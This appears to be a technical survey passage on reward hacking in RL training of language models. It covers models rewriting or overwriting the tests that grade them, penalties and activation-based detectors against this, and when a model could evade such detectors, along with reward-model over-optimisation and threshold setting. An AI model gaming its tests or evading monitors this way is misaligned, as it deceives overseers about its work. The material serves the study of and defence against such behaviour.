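A program that can recognise an exploit directly does not need to infer it from a high score. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying this. A model must combine several given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The model can earn the proxy reward by solving the problem, by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. A separate program checks whether the model has solved the original problem.

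The most susceptible model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after it had learned from about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model. Around 1.2% of those solutions cheated. With GRPO and no countermeasure, it cheated on 96.3% of test problems when it always chose the most likely next token. Khalifa and colleagues then deducted a flat penalty p from the reward for cheating:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest solution that passes the test | 1 |
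| Cheating that passes the test | 1 − p |
| Anything that fails the test | 0 |

Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each brought the rate of cheating below 20%. Larger penalties worked better, and the true reward kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training environment. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the rate of cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on harder problems from LeetCode.

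Although cheating still earned more than failing, these penalties worked, probably because the model could solve most of the problems. A model that succeeds 78% of the time earns 0.78 on average from honest attempts, slightly more than the 0.75 it would earn by cheating under the smallest penalty. But on a problem it cannot solve, cheating still earns more under every penalty tested.

Group normalisation makes this gap more serious. If seven of eight answers fail and the eighth cheats, the cheating answer's advantage is +2.65 whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. The penalty p would have to reach 1 to remove that advantage, and exceed 1 to make cheating worse than failing. Khalifa and colleagues did not test penalties above 0.75.

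Instructions not to modify the test reduced cheating faster than penalties did, but the stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero and the milder wording left it near 40%. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, with almost no cheating and a true reward of about 0.78. This requires a reliable check of every example, but only once.

In this environment, a simple comparison of files detects all cheating. Detectors are rarely so reliable, and a less reliable detector requires a larger penalty. Suppose that a failed program earns 0.5, an exploit earns 3.5, and the penalty for a detected exploit is 3. If the detector catches 90% of exploits, an exploit earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, which is still more than a failed program earns. The penalty would have to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.33, for an exploit to earn less than a failed program.

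In training runs on LeetCode problems with these rewards, a 4-billion-parameter model could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, one run in three ended with widespread cheating. With a perfect detector, the penalty eliminated cheating without harming the model's ability to program. Discarding flagged answers prevented cheating less reliably than penalising them, because it removed the reward for detected cheating but added no penalty.

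### A one-sided penalty inside the group

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also gave small language models write access to the function that tested their solutions to LeetCode problems, but used a detector based on the policy's internal activity. To build it, they wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest effort. The average difference in the model's activity between the two gives a direction, and projecting an answer's activity onto it gives a shortcut score. The paper describes taking the activity at the last token of the prompt, but that would be identical for every answer to the same prompt, so the score presumably comes from the answer itself.

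Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. Wu and Tang reduce the reward only when z is positive. If they also rewarded low scores, the policy could gain by suppressing the activity that the detector measures. They tried two forms, both applied before group normalisation:

- additive: r − αz,
- multiplicative: r · [1 − α · sigmoid(z)].

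The penalty is applied first, so the group's mean and standard deviation are computed from the reduced rewards. The main experiments used α = 2. The cheating and accuracy figures below are percentages on LeetCode test problems, and the models had no access to the test function when accuracy was measured.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy |
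|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Additive penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to the test function | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The multiplicative penalty also worked best on two newer models, reducing cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%.

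With α = 2, the multiplicative form of Wu and Tang's method reverses the rewards of answers with above-average shortcut scores, though they describe it as a discount. For these answers z is positive, so sigmoid(z) is greater than ½ and the factor 1 − 2 · sigmoid(z) is negative. At a given shortcut score, a higher original reward therefore produces a lower final reward. This is close to reflection, except that which rewards are reversed depends on the shortcut detector rather than on the original reward.

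A simplified calculation shows why the change of sign matters. Suppose all cheating answers in a group have the same shortcut score and all honest answers have the same lower score. If a share h of the group cheats, each cheating answer has z = √((1 − h)/h). Successful cheating earns 3.5 before the penalty, and an honest program that runs but fails earns 0.5.

| Share of the group that cheats | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
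|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.50 | 0.17 | −3.17 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.53 | −2.45 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 90% | 2.83 | 1.46 | −0.58 |

All three penalties deter cheating while it is rare. Once it becomes common, cheating answers no longer stand out from the group, and only the last penalty keeps their reward below that of an honest failure. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, whose cheating rate was 84.0% with the multiplicative form at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, with little further change at higher values. Wu and Tang give a different but compatible explanation, that the multiplicative form does better because it concentrates the reduction on answers with high rewards. In practice, shortcut scores vary among cheating answers, so some of these answers score below the group's average and escape any penalty.

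In the same study, models trained without a countermeasure first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, because their solutions couldn't pass the tests they had written. They then solved the problems honestly for a while before going back to rewriting the tests, this time with code that always passed. Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 in a batch of 256. The models returned to cheating sooner when the limit was lower. Without this limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly. Capping the reward for honest work can therefore encourage an exploit that is still rewarded.

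### When a tiny penalty has a large effect

Penalties can also cause a collapse that an exploit would not have caused. Lee and colleagues gave their reasoning model a bonus for short correct answers, and in three runs they also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length, with a weight β of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. All three runs collapsed. Accuracy fell from 88.8% before training to 65.8%, 61.8% and 66.2% respectively, so the weakest penalty lowered accuracy about as much as one ten times stronger.

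Group normalisation explains why the weight made so little difference. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the length term varies, so normalisation cancels β. In a group of 16, no normalised advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to say that the advantages grow without limit as the answers become equally long. But advantages of ordinary size are enough to keep pushing the policy in one direction.

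Lee and colleagues' analysis assumes a reward of −βℓ for a wrong answer of length ℓ, which favours short answers. But the formula they give for these runs subtracts β(1 − ℓ/L), where L is the maximum length, and this favours long answers. If the runs used that formula, the term for wrong answers cannot directly explain why the answers shrank. The bonus for short correct answers is then a more likely cause, and one of the two runs that used only that bonus also collapsed.

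These five runs are also too few to isolate the cause. If the extra term had no effect and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, the one run that didn't collapse would still be one of the two without the term 40% of the time. The wider comparison of 11 reward designs is more persuasive. Designs with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers consistently collapsed, while those that applied a fixed penalty beyond a length limit, or adjusted only the rewards of correct answers, were largely stable.

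A reflected reward is also a continuous penalty, so GRPO magnifies small overshoots in the same way. A fixed deduction for every score above c would avoid this. Like a clip, however, it would give a policy no incentive to return once the policy had moved entirely to an exploit.

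## Where to put the threshold

Clipping, saturation and reflection all need a threshold, set at the score beyond which the reward model is no longer a good guide to true reward. Finding that score requires some measure of true reward. The best-known measurements give a distance instead of a score, because they show how far a policy can move from its starting point before true reward falls.

### The rise and fall of true reward

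In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then trained policies with PPO, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward roughly follows

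R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. The researchers chose the formula because it fitted the data. They note that it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Before that point the gold reward rises, and after it the gold reward falls. If d* is the distance at the peak and x is d/d*, the formula simplifies to

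R(d)/R(d*) = x(1 − log x).

The curve therefore has the same shape around its peak whatever the constants are. A policy that stops at half the optimal KL divergence achieves 95% of the maximum gain, and one that stops at twice the optimal KL achieves 92%. The gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the optimal KL.

With invented constants of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL of about 55. If a researcher underestimated β by 10%, the predicted peak would move to 106, but stopping there would lose only 7% of the gain. A rough fit is therefore good enough to decide when to stop.

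The same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. For best-of-n selection, the formula was R(d) = d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao, Schulman and Hilton proposed this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

### From a distance to a score

A threshold applies to single answers, so it can't be read directly off a peak in KL, which describes a whole policy. Suppose a policy's scores at the peak are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Clipping at 4 would leave half of the original incentive to raise scores, so training would continue past the peak. Clipping at 3 would leave 16%. Reflection at 4 would hold the median score at 4. The right threshold for a given peak therefore depends on the shape of the reward.

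Converting KL into a score is also difficult. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no satisfactory formula for predicting the proxy score from KL, and PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. Some changes to a policy, such as writing "large" instead of "big", can increase KL without affecting either reward.

When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, but PPO peaked at a higher gold reward. This suggests that a designer could get a first estimate of c from best-of-n selection, which needs no training. A pilot training run can also show the proxy score at which true reward peaks, as with the proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues. But both estimates come from optimising the unchanged score. A policy trained on a transformed score may change in other ways, and its true reward may start to fall at a different proxy score.

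### What later work found about the curve

The formula also fits some methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to DPO-like methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation.

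Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not describe neatly how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that includes it. They treat the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy learns from M comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most K, its gain is at most

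σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K matches the early rise with √KL. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N). Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget cannot raise the limit. Doubling the data raises this useful budget by at most 0.69.

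To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Growth is clearly slow, but these figures hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

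Their theory explains why true reward levels off but not why it declines. The proxy in their proof is the average true reward given the comparisons, so a policy that raises the proxy also raises true reward on average. True reward can decline only if the reward model overrates answers that the comparisons barely cover.

### Four sources for the threshold

Designers have used at least four kinds of evidence to place the bend or the cap.

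| Source | Example | What it requires | Moves with the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial runs | Ceiling of 5.0 (Fu and colleagues) | A pilot run and an independent judge | No |
| Reference answers | 85th percentile for each prompt, in the same team's version of LSC | Several scored reference answers per prompt | No |
| Real examples | 75th percentile of positive examples (Weng and colleagues) | Labelled examples, and scores comparable across prompts | No |
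| Running statistics | Running mean plus one standard deviation (Fu and colleagues) | Only the scores from training | Yes |

To find a fixed threshold by trial, a designer must first see a decline. Lambert describes an experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that suggests an inexpensive substitute for the judge. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. A designer could set c to the score at that point, but this method would miss any error that both halves share, such as annotators' preference for long answers.

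The designer has to find the threshold c again for every new reward model. Even with the same reward model, the policy may later find bad answers that score just below c.

A threshold set at a percentile of the reference answers' scores adapts to each prompt, so arbitrary offsets between prompts no longer matter. Fu and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the reference scores, which puts the 85th percentile 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. With ten reference answers, this estimate is typically off by about 0.4 standard deviations if the scores are normal, and it can be off by more if they are not. For example, if 80% of the reference answers are wrong and score 0, and the rest are right and score 5, the fitted 85th percentile is about 3.1, but the real one is 5.

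With a clip, this method limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy, however weak the KL penalty. If c is the true 85th percentile, 15% of the reference answers reach it, so the optimal policy makes no answer more than 6.7 times as likely. If scores are normally distributed and the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the chi-squared theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues then guarantees a gain in true reward of about 0.16 standard deviations as the penalty approaches zero. Choosing the percentile doesn't require a trial run, but estimating the correlation requires some true rewards.

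The weakness is that the percentile reflects what the reference model can do, not where the reward model fails. If the reference answers are poor, the threshold c may be so low that nearly all the trained policy's answers soon score above it and receive the same reward. Drawing new reference answers from the current policy would make the rewards differ again, but if that policy had already learned an exploit, the exploit would raise the threshold too.

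Weng and colleagues set the threshold using the scores of real images or videos that have the desired attribute. Their method, TABO, places the target T at the 75th percentile of these scores and sets the width η to half the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The slope of the reward is then 0.88 at the 25th percentile and 0.5 at the target. If the middle half of the scores is symmetrical, the median lies η below the target, and the slope there is 0.73. The reward therefore flattens gradually over the range of ordinary good examples, and more slowly if their scores vary widely.

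The main risk is that the same score may mean different things for real and generated images. If the generator cannot reach T without exploiting the reward model, the slope stays close to 1, and training keeps pushing towards whatever raises the score. Weng and colleagues reduce the mismatch by training the reward model mostly on real examples that resemble the generator's output, and on pairs with similar content but different labels. In a test on muscular figures, the mean attribute percentile was 62.9 with this reward model and 57.3 with one trained on the original real data. That result supports the reward model more than the threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that T does not guarantee that outputs stay within the range of real data.

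Running statistics are the easiest to obtain, but a threshold based on them can rise as the policy exploits the reward. Computing the mean and standard deviation only once, on the initial policy's answers, would prevent this. The result would be a cruder version of the reference percentile, with one threshold for all prompts.

### Where predicted preference stops matching judged quality

A designer can also choose the threshold by checking where the reward model's predictions stop matching judged win rates. In the calibration test by Fu and colleagues, predicted preferences tracked win rates only up to about 0.8, which would put the threshold about 1.4 points above each prompt's reference score. Methods that changed the reward model itself were less well calibrated overall than reward shaping.

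A policy's answers may have an average predicted preference of 0.8 because half score 0.6 and the other half nearly 1, so the average does not show which individual scores are unreliable.

A more basic problem is that an overconfident score can still rank answers correctly on average, as it does when its errors are normally distributed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also normally distributed and varies as much as the errors, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that such noise could not have caused the decline they observed.

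The threshold should therefore be where judged quality stops rising, which may be higher than the point where quality falls behind the prediction. Several of Fu and colleagues' policies eventually got worse, so 0.8 is a cautious estimate for their reward model.

### Errors among the best answers

The cost of a misplaced threshold depends on how well the proxy ranks the answers above it. *Chasing the Tail*, by researchers at Scale AI, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Chicago, makes this precise. Its theorem assumes that true rewards under the reference model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy is a function f of the true reward that may rearrange the answers but keeps the same even spread. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy's expected true reward is then

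∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of an answer with proxy score u. The KL divergence depends only on the spread of proxy scores, so it is the same for every f. The formula gives these values for expected true reward:

| Penalty weight β | Correct ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
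| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Reversing the top half makes true reward rise and then fall as the penalty weakens, whereas reversing the bottom half hardly matters once the penalty is weak.

The same set-up can be used to work out the effect of a cap, although the paper does not consider one. If a clip at 0.5 gives the whole top half the same reward, the expected true reward at β = 0.1 is 0.69 whether the proxy ranks that half correctly or backwards. Without the clip, it is 0.90 if the ranking is correct and 0.60 if it is backwards. If these are the only two possibilities, clipping gives a higher expected true reward only when the backwards ranking is more than about twice as likely as the correct one.

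The paper's remedy is to improve the ranking at the top using rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. To refine a rubric, another model compares two answers and adds criteria that distinguish them. The researchers used pairs from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), pairs from a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and a diverse set from several strong models.

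They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each kind of rubric. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which removed any difference in preferences between rubric writer and judge. The table shows, in percentages, how often each rubric agreed with the judge on pairs of strong and weak answers, counting ties as errors, and the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

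| Rubric | Agreement, strong answers | Agreement, weak answers | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Refined with 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

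The two rubrics refined with a single pair support the theorem most clearly. The rubric refined with the great pair was more accurate on strong answers and less accurate on weak ones, and the policy trained with it won more often. The last two rows fit the theorem less well, because the diverse rubric was slightly less accurate on strong answers but still led to the better policy.

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined, while those trained on the diverse rubrics showed over-optimisation only late in training. A rubric's reward cannot exceed 1, so these runs show that a fixed upper limit does not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

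### Learned and exact rewards

Lambert contrasts learned reward models with the reward functions of traditional reinforcement learning, which designers intend to capture the whole task. If a reward does capture the whole task, it tracks the goal at every score. Capping it may still stabilize the critic, but otherwise only discards information. For a reward r that is never negative, the expected value is the integral of P(r > τ) over all thresholds τ from zero upwards, and clipping at c removes the part of the integral above c.

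*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives extra weight to the probabilities of rare, high rewards. In maze navigation, object localisation and code optimisation, the method used these high-reward samples to avoid settling on mediocre solutions. For example, suppose the reward is the speedup of a rewritten program that is known to be correct. With a cap at 2, a rare tenfold speedup would earn no more than a common twofold one, and training would lose the signal that this method uses.

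An exact checker is still a proxy if its criteria leave out part of the goal. In an example from *Chasing the Tail*, a user described serious medical symptoms. Two strong answers tied under the original rubric, although only one said that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Capping the score would have left them tied. The researchers separated them by adding a criterion for urgent imaging.
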